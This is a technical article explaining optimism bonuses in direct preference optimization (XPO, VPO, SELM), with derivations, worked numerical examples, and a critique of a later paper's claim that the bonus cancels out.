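# Optimism bonuses in direct preference optimization

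## Learning from preferences, and why a model may need to explore

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, and training then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. An optimism bonus is an extra term in the DPO loss that pushes the model towards responses that might be very good but have not yet been compared with others, so that an annotator can judge them. This only makes sense if annotators keep comparing new responses during training.

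### From comparisons to the DPO loss

A preference dataset is a list of triples, each containing a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Such data is appealing partly because relative judgments of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced the method.

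To get from choices to numbers, nearly everyone in this literature assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has an unobserved reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that $y$ beats $y'$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With a gap of 0, each response is equally likely to win. The better response wins 73 per cent of the time with a gap of 1, and 95 per cent with a gap of 3. Annotators in this model are noisy, so one comparison provides very little evidence of which response is better.

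Before DPO the usual recipe was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. Developers first fit a reward function to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. They then adjust the policy, meaning the language model viewed as a probability distribution $\pi(y|x)$ over responses, to maximise

$$J(r,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot|x))\big].$$

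KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when $\pi$ equals the reference policy $\pi_{\rm ref}$, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and it grows as $\pi$ moves away. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the fitted reward is accurate and stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

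This objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, define

$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The objective for that prompt simplifies to $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_r)$. The policy appears only in the KL term, which reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi_r$. So $\pi_r$ is the best policy for the reward $r$, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the best attainable value.

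When $\beta$ is small, the optimal policy may almost always produce a response that the starting model almost never produces. For example, if a response has probability 0.01 under $\pi_{\rm ref}$ and its reward is 1 higher than that of every alternative, the optimal policy produces it 2.7 per cent of the time at $\beta=1$ and 99.6 per cent of the time at $\beta=0.1$.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, since it sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues get round this by reading the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

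$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss that involves the policy alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm DPO}(\pi) = -\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)} \log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

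The quantity $\beta\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x))$ is the implicit reward. Minimising the loss fits this reward to the comparisons, and $\pi$ is already the optimal policy for it, so DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes DPO's wide adoption to this, because it reduces compute and makes the method easier to write from scratch, which let many more people experiment.

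Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no comparison probability. In general, $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y)+c(x)$ fit any set of comparisons equally well, for any function $c$. Rafailov and colleagues show that two such rewards also share the same optimal policy, so plain DPO can ignore the difference. But *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that the maximum value of the objective, $\max_\pi J(r,\pi)$, increases by the average of $c(x)$. A method that favours reward functions with high value must therefore first fix a zero point for the reward.

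### What the comparisons leave open

In its original form, DPO is an offline method. It trains on a fixed set of comparisons, collected once and typically between responses from the fine-tuned model. The loss includes log-probabilities only for responses in this dataset, so the implicit reward for any other response depends on how the network extrapolates.

How much this hurts depends on coverage, roughly the probability that the sampling distribution gives to the responses a good policy would produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure it by the largest ratio $\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)$ over all prompts and responses. An example shows why this ratio matters. Suppose a reward estimate is exact everywhere except on one response, where it is too high by 1, and the reference policy produces this response once in 1,000 tries. The average error on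 data from the reference policy is 0.001, too small to notice on a validation set. If training then makes the policy produce that response half the time, the average error under the new policy is 0.5, which is 500 times larger. The KL penalty doesn't rule out this change, because the divergence is less than 3. Song and colleagues make the general point that the error can grow exponentially between the reference policy and the new one even when the KL divergence is bounded.

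They then prove that offline DPO is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy only if the data cover every policy in this sense. RLHF that samples from its own policy to control the KL term needs the data to cover only policies near the reference. They also discuss the odd finding, reported by several groups, that DPO can lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses. The lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset. This helps if the network has generalised correctly to better answers, but otherwise training has promoted answers that no annotator saw.

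### Collecting comparisons during training

The obvious remedy is to keep asking. Online DPO starts from $\pi_{\rm ref}$ and repeats a short loop:

1. Draw a prompt and sample two responses from the current policy.
2. Have an annotator pick the better one.
3. Add the comparison to the dataset and minimise the DPO loss again to get the next policy.

Human annotators are too slow and costly to label responses in such a loop, so a model often does it instead. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes the online AI feedback method of Guo and colleagues, in which a second language model chooses between the two responses at every training step. Iterative DPO runs the same loop in a few large rounds instead of many small ones. Some versions refit on all the comparisons gathered so far, while *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy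 Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses one that uses only the newest batch.

Kim and colleagues cite many experiments in which the loop beat offline training, and they found the same in their own. The loop also corrects one kind of mistake, overestimated reward, almost automatically. If the current reward estimate is too high for some response, the policy will produce that response often, annotators will mark it down, and the next fit will lower the estimate.

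Underestimating a response's reward causes the trouble. Consider a single prompt with three possible responses. The reference policy gives A probability 0.5, B 0.499 and C 0.001, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The true rewards are 0.5 for A, 0 for B and 1.5 for C. Almost all early comparisons will be between A and B, so suppose the fit gets the difference between their rewards exactly right. The data are consistent with any reward for C. Suppose the network leaves it at 0, the same as B's.

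According to the closed form, the next policy produces C about once in 75,000 samples. Before training, the rate was once in 1,000, so learning something true about A has made C roughly 75 times harder to find. The optimal policy would produce C about 98 per cent of the time. If the estimate for C does not change, another 1,000 rounds with two samples each have less than a 3 per cent chance of producing C even once. One appearance might not be enough, because C would still lose 27 per cent of its comparisons with A.

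Real networks generalise between similar responses, so C's estimate would usually not stay fixed like this, but nothing in the loop ensures that it moves in the right direction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) illustrate the same situation in *Self-Exploring Language Models* with two reward curves that pass through the same observed points but differ where there are no observations. Nothing in ordinary training favours one curve over the other. They argue that samples from the resulting policy tend to cluster around local optima.

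Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this way of gathering data passive exploration, because its only source of variety is the randomness of sampling. They give the example of a proof that is both new and correct, which a model is unlikely to find by chance. They prove that online DPO can need a number of rounds exponential in $1/\beta$ when the reference policy covers the good responses poorly. However, Kim and colleagues prove that plain on-policy sampling improves its coverage from round to round once the batches are large enough.

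### Regret, and acting on the hopeful estimate

The simplest form of this old problem is the multi-armed bandit, in which an algorithm picks one of several options ("arms") each round and observes only that arm's reward. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes a tradeoff between exploration, trying arms to learn about them, and exploitation, choosing the arm that looks best so far. The standard measure of success is regret, which is the best arm's average reward minus the chosen arm's average reward, summed over all rounds. An algorithm learns if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round approaches zero. For language models, the same definition applies with $J(r,\pi)$ in place of the arm's average reward. In the example of A, B and C, the optimal policy has value 0.81 and the stuck policy 0.43, so each further round with the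 stuck policy adds 0.38 to the regret.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a simple example with two arms. Arm 1 always yields a reward of 1/2. Arm 2 yields 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. A greedy algorithm tries each arm once, then always picks the one with the higher observed average. With probability 1/4, arm 2 yields 0 on its first try, and the algorithm never tries it again. It then loses 1/4 per round on average compared with choosing arm 2, or about 250 over 1,000 rounds. More data doesn't correct the mistake, because all of it is about arm 1. The same greedy rule would work well if the algorithm could see both arms' rewards in every round.

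One fix is to pick an arm at random every so often. That works, but it goes on spending tries on arms that are plainly bad. The more economical fix is optimism: give each arm the most favourable value that the data still allow, and play the arm for which this value is highest. The upper confidence bound algorithm does so by adding a margin to the observed average $\hat f$ of an arm that it has tried $n$ times,

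$$\hat f + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(2T^2A/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds, $A$ the number of arms and $\delta$ the tolerated probability that some true average falls outside its interval. Run it on the unlucky case, with $T=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$. After one try each, arm 1 scores $0.5+6.0=6.5$ and arm 2 scores $0+6.0=6.0$. (Rewards never exceed 1, so the early scores are absurd as predictions, but only their order matters.) Arm 1 gets the third round. Its margin falls to 4.3 and its score to 4.8, so arm 2 gets the fourth. The bad first draw has delayed arm 2 by one round where the greedy rule would have discarded it.

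This keeps regret low because, as long as the intervals contain the true values, the loss in any round is at most the width of the chosen arm's interval. A round can have a large loss only if that interval is wide, and playing the arm narrows it, so the number of such rounds is limited. Regret is therefore of order $\sqrt{AT}$, up to a logarithmic factor, and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

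### Optimism without intervals

None of this carries over directly to a language model. The formula needs a count of how often each arm has come up, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. Almost all of them will always have a count of zero. A usable margin would have to come from the network itself, as an estimate of how far off its predicted reward could be for a response it has never produced. Mei and colleagues describe building such intervals as extremely difficult for arbitrary neural networks, let alone large language models, and give this as a main reason why earlier preference methods left optimism out. Training several reward models and using their disagreement to approximate uncertainty is possible, but Zhang and colleagues object to the amount of computation this requires. The theoretical literature has optimistic algorithms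 for very general settings, but Xie and colleagues note that the most powerful of them are computationally intractable in general.

The principle can also be stated in terms of whole environments instead of intervals for each arm, as *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) does. One considers every environment consistent with the data and acts as if the most favourable were the true one. For preferences, an environment is a reward function. One can therefore fit the reward as usual but add a term, with weight $\alpha$, that favours rewards under which a good policy could achieve a high value. In the three-response example, raising the estimate for B would contradict many recorded comparisons and worsen the fit, while raising the estimate for C would contradict none. The extra term therefore raises the estimate for C, the policy produces C, and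 an annotator either confirms the high estimate or starts to bring it down. The uncertainty never has to be computed, since changing the reward worsens the fitting loss where there are data but not where there are none. Because of the closed form, the added term also reduces to a simple expression in the policy's log-probabilities, once a convention has fixed the zero point of the reward.

Three groups published versions of this idea in May 2024. Mei and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Google proposed value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO). The other two groups cite their paper under the name of Shicong Cen. Shenao Zhang, Donghan Yu and co-authors at Northwestern University, Microsoft and Peking University proposed self-exploring language models (SELM). Tengyang Xie, Dylan Foster, Akshay Krishnamurthy, Corby Rosset, Ahmed Awadallah and Alexander Rakhlin proposed exploratory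 preference optimization (XPO). They dated their preprint 30 May and noted that the other two papers had gone online just before it.

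## How the bonus is derived and what it pushes on

XPO, VPO and SELM all follow the same rule of fitting the data but leaning towards estimates that imply a high value. Control theorists developed this rule in 1982 to correct a specific fault in maximum likelihood.

### The fault in maximum likelihood

A controller running a system with unknown dynamics can compute, at every step, the parameters that make its past observations most likely, then act as if those parameters were correct. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the early results on this approach. Mandl proved in 1974 that the estimates converge to the true parameters if a certain identifiability condition holds, but the condition fails even in a two-armed bandit. Borkar and Varaiya showed in 1979 that without this condition, the estimates settle on parameters that correctly predict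 what the controller observes under its own policy, but they can stay wrong forever about actions it no longer takes.

Kumar and Becker noticed in 1982 that this error goes in only one direction. Suppose the estimates have settled on parameters $\theta$. The controller follows the best policy for $\theta$, and $\theta$ correctly predicts that policy's results. The best value achievable under $\theta$ therefore equals what the controller earns, which cannot exceed the true optimum. So the settled estimate of the best value can be too low but never too high. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the stuck policy's predicted reward was 0.43 and it earned 0.43, while 0.81 was available.

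Their cure was a bias in the opposite direction. Kumar (2020), in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, writes it as

$$\hat\theta_t = \arg\max_\theta\;\Big\{\log\text{-likelihood}_t(\theta) + \alpha(t)\,J(\theta)\Big\},\qquad \alpha(t)\to\infty,\quad \frac{\alpha(t)}{t}\to 0,$$

where $J(\theta)$ is the best value achievable if $\theta$ is true. The weight $\alpha(t)$ grows, so the bias never stops mattering for actions without data. But it grows more slowly than the number of observations $t$, so the likelihood wins wherever data keep arriving. *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) gives a slightly different form, which multiplies the likelihood by $J(\theta)^{\alpha(t)}$ and so adds $\alpha(t)\log J(\theta)$ to its logarithm. The idea is still in use outside language models: *Optimistic World Models* (2026)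 starts from the same bias of maximum likelihood to motivate exploration by deep reinforcement learning agents that learn a model of their environment.

*Maximize to Explore* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) connects the earlier work to the 2024 methods. Previous optimistic algorithms for general function classes kept a set of hypotheses that fitted the data well enough and searched it for the most favourable one, which is a constrained problem that is difficult to solve. Liu and Lu's group removed the constraint by maximising a single weighted sum, the best value under a hypothesis minus that hypothesis's estimation error, with a weight set in advance. They proved that the algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes for a broad family of problems, whereas Kumar and Becker had a guarantee only in the limit. Shenao Zhang, the first author of SELM, was a co-author, and Mei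 and colleagues follow the same proof for VPO.

### Fixing the zero point

For preferences, write $\ell(r,\mathcal D)$ for the Bradley–Terry loss of a reward $r$ on the comparisons $\mathcal D$, and $J^\star(r)=\max_\pi J(r,\pi)$ for the best value that any policy could reach under $r$, net of the KL penalty. Copying the 1982 recipe gives

$$\min_r\;\big\{\ell(r,\mathcal D) - \alpha\,J^\star(r)\big\}.$$

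This problem has no solution. Adding a constant to every reward raises $J^\star$ without changing the fit, so the objective can fall without limit while the reward gives no information about which response to try.

Mei and colleagues repair this by restricting the search to rewards with

$$\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\rm cal}}[r(x,y)] = 0,$$

where the calibration distribution $\pi_{\rm cal}$ is any fixed distribution over responses. One condition covers all prompts at once. Only the average shift over prompts affects $J^\star$, and the condition forces that average to be zero. It also excludes no preference model, since anyone can shift a reward until its average is zero. In the version that they published at ICLR 2025, Mei and colleagues add that the zero could be any other constant without changing the algorithm.

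With the zero point in place, $J^\star$ turns into something that a language model can compute. Rearranging the closed form for the optimal policy gives, for every single response,

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)} = \beta\log Z(x).$$

The right-hand side does not contain $y$. The left-hand side therefore has the same average under every distribution of responses. Averaged over $\pi_r$ and over prompts, it is the reward minus the KL penalty, which is $J^\star(r)$. Averaged over $\pi_{\rm cal}$ it must give the same number, but there the reward part is zero by convention. So

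$$J^\star(r) = -\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\rm cal}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}\right].$$

Nobody has to compute $Z(x)$ or sample from the optimal policy. Every policy is optimal for some reward in the restricted class, so one can search over policies directly, as in DPO. Dropping the part that depends only on $\pi_{\rm ref}$ leaves

$$\min_\pi\;\Big\{\mathcal L_{\rm DPO}(\pi) + \alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\rm cal}}\big[\log\pi(y|x)\big]\Big\}.$$

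The optimism bonus adds the average log-probability of responses from $\pi_{\rm cal}$ to the DPO loss. Since training minimises the sum, the bonus pushes those log-probabilities down.

Zhang and colleagues derive the bonus without a constraint. They define it as the largest achievable difference between the reward of the policy's responses and the reward of the reference policy's responses, again net of the KL penalty. Any shift in the reward cancels in this difference, and the result is the same formula with $\pi_{\rm cal}=\pi_{\rm ref}$.

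Xie and colleagues derive the bonus differently. For the optimal policy, the implicit reward of each response equals its true reward minus a value $V(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. Rearranging gives $V(x)=r(x,y)-\beta\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x))$. The true reward of a given response is fixed, so a policy that gives it a lower log-probability implies a higher value. Because this equation holds for each response, a single response from $\pi_{\rm ref}$ can replace the average. XPO therefore adds $\log\pi$ on sampled reference responses, with a weight that absorbs the factor $\beta$.

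Calibration removes only the free shift. The reward of a response that appears in no comparison can still grow without limit, and $J^\star$ grows with it, while the other rewards fall to keep the average at zero. In terms of the policy, $\log\pi(y|x)$ has no lower bound. The proofs therefore need a further bound. Xie and colleagues assume that $|\log(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})|$ never exceeds $V_{\max}/\beta$ for a constant $V_{\max}$, Zhang and colleagues bound the same log-ratio by a constant, and Mei and colleagues bound the parameters of a linear reward.

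### Why avoiding familiar responses counts as optimism

The bonus lowers the probability of ordinary responses without specifying better ones. It is optimistic because a policy can be read as implying a reward for which it is optimal. Under that reward, the familiar responses that $\pi_{\rm cal}$ produces are worth zero on average, and the KL penalty lowers the objective when the policy moves away from $\pi_{\rm ref}$. The policy therefore moves away from familiar responses only if its implied reward is high enough elsewhere to outweigh the penalty, and the identity for $J^\star$ gives the exact size of the gain.

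Mei and colleagues interpret the bonus as pushing $\pi$ away from $\pi_{\rm cal}$, because $-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\rm cal}}[\log\pi]$ equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm cal}\|\pi)$ plus a constant. When $\pi_{\rm cal}=\pi_{\rm ref}$, the bonus rewards distance from $\pi_{\rm ref}$ and the RLHF objective penalises it, but they measure that distance with KL divergences in opposite directions. The penalty uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})$, which is large when the new policy often produces responses that the old one rarely did. The bonus uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}\|\pi)$, which is large when the new policy rarely produces responses that were common under the old one. Zhang and colleagues also point out that in the DPO gradient the distance from $\pi_{\rm ref}$ affects only the size of each step, while the bonus changes the step's direction.

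Which direction? The simplest case is a policy with one adjustable score (a logit) for every response, where the probabilities are the exponentiated scores divided by their sum. Gradient descent on the bonus then changes the score of response $y$ in proportion to

$$\pi(y|x)-\pi_{\rm cal}(y|x).$$

The score goes up if the current policy produces $y$ more often than $\pi_{\rm cal}$ does, and down if it produces $y$ less often. The expression contains no measure of uncertainty. When $\pi_{\rm cal}=\pi_{\rm ref}$, it amplifies any existing departure from the reference policy.

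Zhang and colleagues describe the same behaviour more favourably. They rewrite the gradient of the bonus as an average over the current policy's own responses, in which each response's log-probability falls with weight $\exp(-\hat r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. Responses with low implicit reward are pushed down most, so probability shifts towards those with high implicit reward. They add a theorem that, for any policy $\pi$ in the class, minimising the bonus term lowers the likelihood of responses from the distribution that minimises $\pi$'s implicit reward while staying close to $\pi$. The theorem is correct but weaker than it seems, because this distribution is $\pi\exp(-\hat r/\beta)$, and since $\hat r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})$, it equals $\pi_{\rm ref}$ for every choice of $\pi$. The theorem therefore restates that the bonus lowers the likelihood of reference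 responses, without identifying any particular bad ones.

Uncertainty enters only through the DPO loss, which counteracts the bonus where there are many comparisons but not where there are none. The loss has to gain weight relative to the bonus over time, as in the 1982 rule. In VPO this happens because the loss is a sum over all comparisons while $\alpha$ stays fixed during a run. Zhang and colleagues also expect the DPO loss to dominate eventually, but they write it as an average over the dataset, so it does not grow as data are added. Their $\alpha$ therefore has to be small, and in their regret theorem it shrinks as the planned number of rounds increases.

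### The opposite sign for fixed datasets

With a fixed dataset no annotator will ever check a hopeful guess. An overestimated response then stays overestimated, and training steers the policy towards it. The usual answer is pessimism, which means judging a policy by the least favourable reward that the data allow. Mei and colleagues get it by changing one sign:

$$\min_r\{\ell(r,\mathcal D)+\alpha J^\star(r)\}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \min_\pi\Big\{\mathcal L_{\rm DPO}(\pi)-\alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\rm cal}}[\log\pi(y|x)]\Big\}.$$

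Training now raises the log-probability of familiar responses. If $\pi_{\rm cal}$ is the distribution of preferred responses in the dataset, the extra term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on those responses. Engineers were already adding this term to DPO because it stops the probability of preferred responses from falling.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, reach the same loss from the worst case. (Its first two authors are also those of *Maximize to Explore*.) They look for the policy that does best against an adversary. The adversary picks a reward that fits the data reasonably well but makes the policy look as bad as possible compared with a baseline policy:

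$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\rm base}}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})\Big)+\ell(r,\mathcal D)\Big\}.$$

The baseline serves as $\pi_{\rm cal}$ because subtracting its reward removes the free shift. If the maximum and minimum can be swapped, the inner maximum over policies has the familiar closed form, and the problem becomes minimizing the DPO loss plus an imitation loss on baseline responses. The swap is provably valid under conditions on the reward class, which a compact convex class meets. The resulting policy also provably falls short of any policy the dataset covers by at most a gap that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

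Their smallest example has three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and a reference policy that produces them with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The dataset contains one comparison, in which $a$ beat $b$. The DPO loss is lowest when $b$ has probability zero, regardless of how the rest is split between $a$ and $c$. A policy that produces $a$ half the time and $c$ half the time therefore minimizes the loss, although $c$ is the worst response and the dataset has no comparison involving it. Adding $-\log\pi(a)$ to the loss puts all the probability on $a$. In online training, the DPO loss leaves the same freedom, but putting some probability on $c$ can be useful because a few samples of it have little downside and reveal whether it is any good.

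The sign also affects how hard the minimisation is. $J^\star(r)$ is a maximum of functions that are linear in $r$, so it is convex. Adding it to the convex loss $\ell$ keeps the problem convex in the reward, so every local minimum is a global one. Subtracting it, as optimism requires, breaks this. Xie and colleagues say that the optimistic term makes their objective non-convex even for simple log-linear policies, and they expect the minimisation to get harder as $\beta$ approaches zero. Their guarantee applies to the true minimiser, which gradient descent may not find.

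### Three responses, worked through

A calculation from the formulas shows how far apart these two can be. Take one prompt and three responses $y_1,y_2,y_3$, with $\pi_{\rm ref}=(0.60,\,0.39,\,0.01)$ and $\pi_{\rm cal}=\pi_{\rm ref}$. Annotators have compared $y_1$ with $y_2$ many times and the two have tied, but nobody has compared $y_3$ with anything. To fit the ties, the implicit rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ must be equal, so the policy has to keep their probabilities in the ratio 60 to 39. The DPO loss is the same for any probability of $y_3$, so only the bonus determines that probability.

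Minimising the bonus term maximises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}\|\pi)$. If we require $|\log(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})|$ to be at most 4 for every response, a bound similar to those in the theorems, then $\pi(y_3)$ can range from about 0.0002 to 0.55.

| $\pi(y_3)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}\Vert\pi)$ | Push on the score of $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.030 | −0.0098 |
| 0.005 | 0.0019 | −0.005 |
| 0.01 (reference) | 0 | 0 |
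| 0.02 | 0.0031 | +0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.071 | +0.09 |
| 0.55 | 0.73 | +0.54 |

The best policy by this measure is at the bottom, where KL is about 0.73. It produces the untested response $y_3$ more than half the time, so an annotator would soon find out how good that response is, which is what optimism is supposed to achieve.

Training, however, starts in the middle of the table, at $\pi=\pi_{\rm ref}$, where the expected gradient of the bonus is zero. A small step in either direction lowers the loss, because KL is zero at the start and positive everywhere else. If the first step happens to lower $\pi(y_3)$, the bonus keeps lowering it, and the run ends at the top of the table, with KL at 0.03 and the untested response 50 times rarer than before. This local optimum discourages exploration, even though the global optimum encourages it.

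The stuck policy from the earlier example with A, B and C is in a worse position because it already produces C, the best response, far less often than $\pi_{\rm ref}$ does, so the gradient of the bonus pushes C further down. The anchored value $J^\star$ is 0.1814 when C's estimated reward equals B's. As that estimate rises, $J^\star$ dips to 0.1810 before climbing to 0.56 at C's true reward of 1.5. An exact minimiser would jump across the dip. Gradient descent has to cross it some other way, which is easier because the dip is shallow. For example, the network might generalise from similar responses that did well.

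The expected gradient is zero at the start, but the gradient on any one sample is not. In the three-response example, a single response drawn from $\pi_{\rm ref}$ is $y_1$ or $y_2$ in 99 cases out of 100, and the score of $y_3$ then rises by 0.01 units. In the remaining case, the response is $y_3$, and its score falls by 0.99 units. These changes cancel on average. But if $\pi_{\rm ref}$ produces a response only once in a million samples, most training runs never draw it, so its score never gets the decrease that would cancel the increases. This applies to nearly every possible response of a language model. The upward push on each is tiny because it is proportional to the response's current probability, and it goes mostly to unsampled responses that are already relatively probable under the policy.

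The choice of $\pi_{\rm cal}$ matters for the same reason. If it covers only the two familiar responses, with probabilities 0.606 and 0.394, the push on $y_3$ is $\pi(y_3)$, which is always positive. The starting point is then no longer stationary, the dip disappears, and following the gradient leads to the exploring optimum. A calibration distribution of responses annotators have already judged is therefore safer than one that gives some weight to the responses one hopes to discover.

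### The claim that the bonus cancels out

A later paper argues that there is nothing to analyse because the bonus has no effect at all. In a paper presented at ICLR 2026, Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, first define what a bonus must do. Let $\mathcal L_{\rm bonus}$ be the quantity that training tries to increase, and let $\pi_s$ be the mixture of policies that produced the data so far. Their Definition 3.1 counts a bonus as optimistic when its mixed second derivative is negative:

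$$\frac{\partial^2\mathcal L_{\rm bonus}}{\partial\pi_s(y|x)\,\partial\pi(y|x)}<0.$$

The less often earlier policies sampled a response, the more strongly the bonus should push up its probability. Because $\pi_s$ can't be computed, the derivation uses $\pi_{\rm ref}$ instead.

Their Lemma 3.1 concerns $\mathcal L_{\rm bonus}=\max_\pi J(r,\pi)$, which they attribute to VPO and SELM. It states that a reward trained with this bonus and a reward trained without it lead to the same set of policies. The proof is short. The closed form turns the bonus into

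$$J^\star(r)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\log\sum_y\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\Big].$$

Next they replace $r$ with the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})$, as DPO does. The exponential becomes $\pi/\pi_{\rm ref}$ and the sum becomes $\sum_y\pi(y|x)=1$. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so only the plain DPO loss remains.

The error is replacing the reward with its implicit reward in $J^\star$. The two differ by $\beta\log Z(x)$. This difference cancels in the DPO loss, which is why Rafailov and colleagues could ignore it, but it doesn't cancel in $J^\star$, where its average over prompts is the entire bonus. Substituting the implicit reward amounts to choosing, for each policy, the shift that makes its best achievable value zero, so every policy looks equally promising by construction.

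In the three-response example, the exploring policy has $\pi(y_3)=0.55$. With $\beta=0.1$, its implicit rewards are about −0.078 for $y_1$ and $y_2$ and 0.400 for $y_3$, and $J^\star$ is zero by the lemma. VPO requires the average reward under $\pi_{\rm ref}$ to be zero, so it adds 0.073 to all three rewards. This leaves every comparison probability unchanged but raises $J^\star$ to 0.073. For the reference policy, $J^\star$ is zero under either convention, so only the anchored bonus distinguishes the two policies.

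The lemma is correct that, without an anchor, $J^\star$ carries no information about which policy is better and the objective with the bonus has no minimum. But the lemma leaves out the calibration condition, which Mei and colleagues impose before they derive anything, and the reference policy's reward, which Zhang and colleagues subtract in their starting objective.

Li and colleagues come close to saying this. They grant in their main text that many implemented bonuses work in practice, and in an appendix they attribute this to "adaptations and approximations". For SELM, they find that the original bonus becomes zero and that the subtracted term leaves $-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\rm ref}}[\log\pi]$, which is the SELM bonus. They also show that the implemented bonuses of SELM, XPO and VPO are special cases of their general family, which they designed to meet Definition 3.1. So the dispute is over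 whether the anchor is part of the theory or a practical patch, and the derivations in the original papers show that it is part of the theory.

Their experiments support this. They trained a version without the anchoring, called the failed exploratory bonus. With the KL penalty, its win rate against the Mistral base model was 78.42 per cent, the same as DPO's to two decimal places, as it must be if the term is zero. SELM scored 77.56, VPO 78.57 and XPO 79.71. These differences are too small to show that any bonus helps, but a term that cancelled exactly would have produced no difference from DPO. Mei and colleagues had also tested VPO on an artificial bandit with ten responses and $\pi_{\rm cal}=\pi_{\rm ref}$. With a suitable $\alpha$, its regret over 50 runs was slightly higher than that of plain maximum likelihood in the first 100 iterations and lower in the long run, as is usual for a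 method that explores more at the start.

Definition 3.1 is also a weaker test than it appears. Up to a constant factor, the derivative of the SELM bonus with respect to $\pi(y|x)$ is $-\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)/\pi(y|x)$. With $\pi$ fixed, this is less negative for responses that are rarer under $\pi_{\rm ref}$, so the bonus satisfies the definition. But at the start of training, $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\rm ref}$ and the derivative is −1 for every response. Because probabilities must sum to one, equal derivatives leave them unchanged, and the bonus has zero expected gradient. VPO with a fixed $\pi_{\rm cal}$ unrelated to $\pi_{\rm ref}$ has the opposite mismatch. Its derivative, $-\pi_{\rm cal}/\pi$, doesn't depend on $\pi_{\rm ref}$, so it meets the definition only at the boundary. Yet if $\pi_{\rm cal}$ is restricted to familiar responses, the bonus encourages exploration from the first step.

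Li and colleagues also raise a stronger objection to VPO. In practice, the method estimates the average over $\pi_{\rm cal}$ from rejected responses, and they object that the average reward of these responses is not zero, although the derivation requires it to be. The remark that Mei and colleagues added for ICLR answers this objection as stated, because the average reward can be any constant. But the derivation also requires $\pi_{\rm cal}$ to be fixed and independent of the algorithm. Rejected responses come from a policy that changes every round, so the zero point changes too, and the regret theorem does not cover that case.

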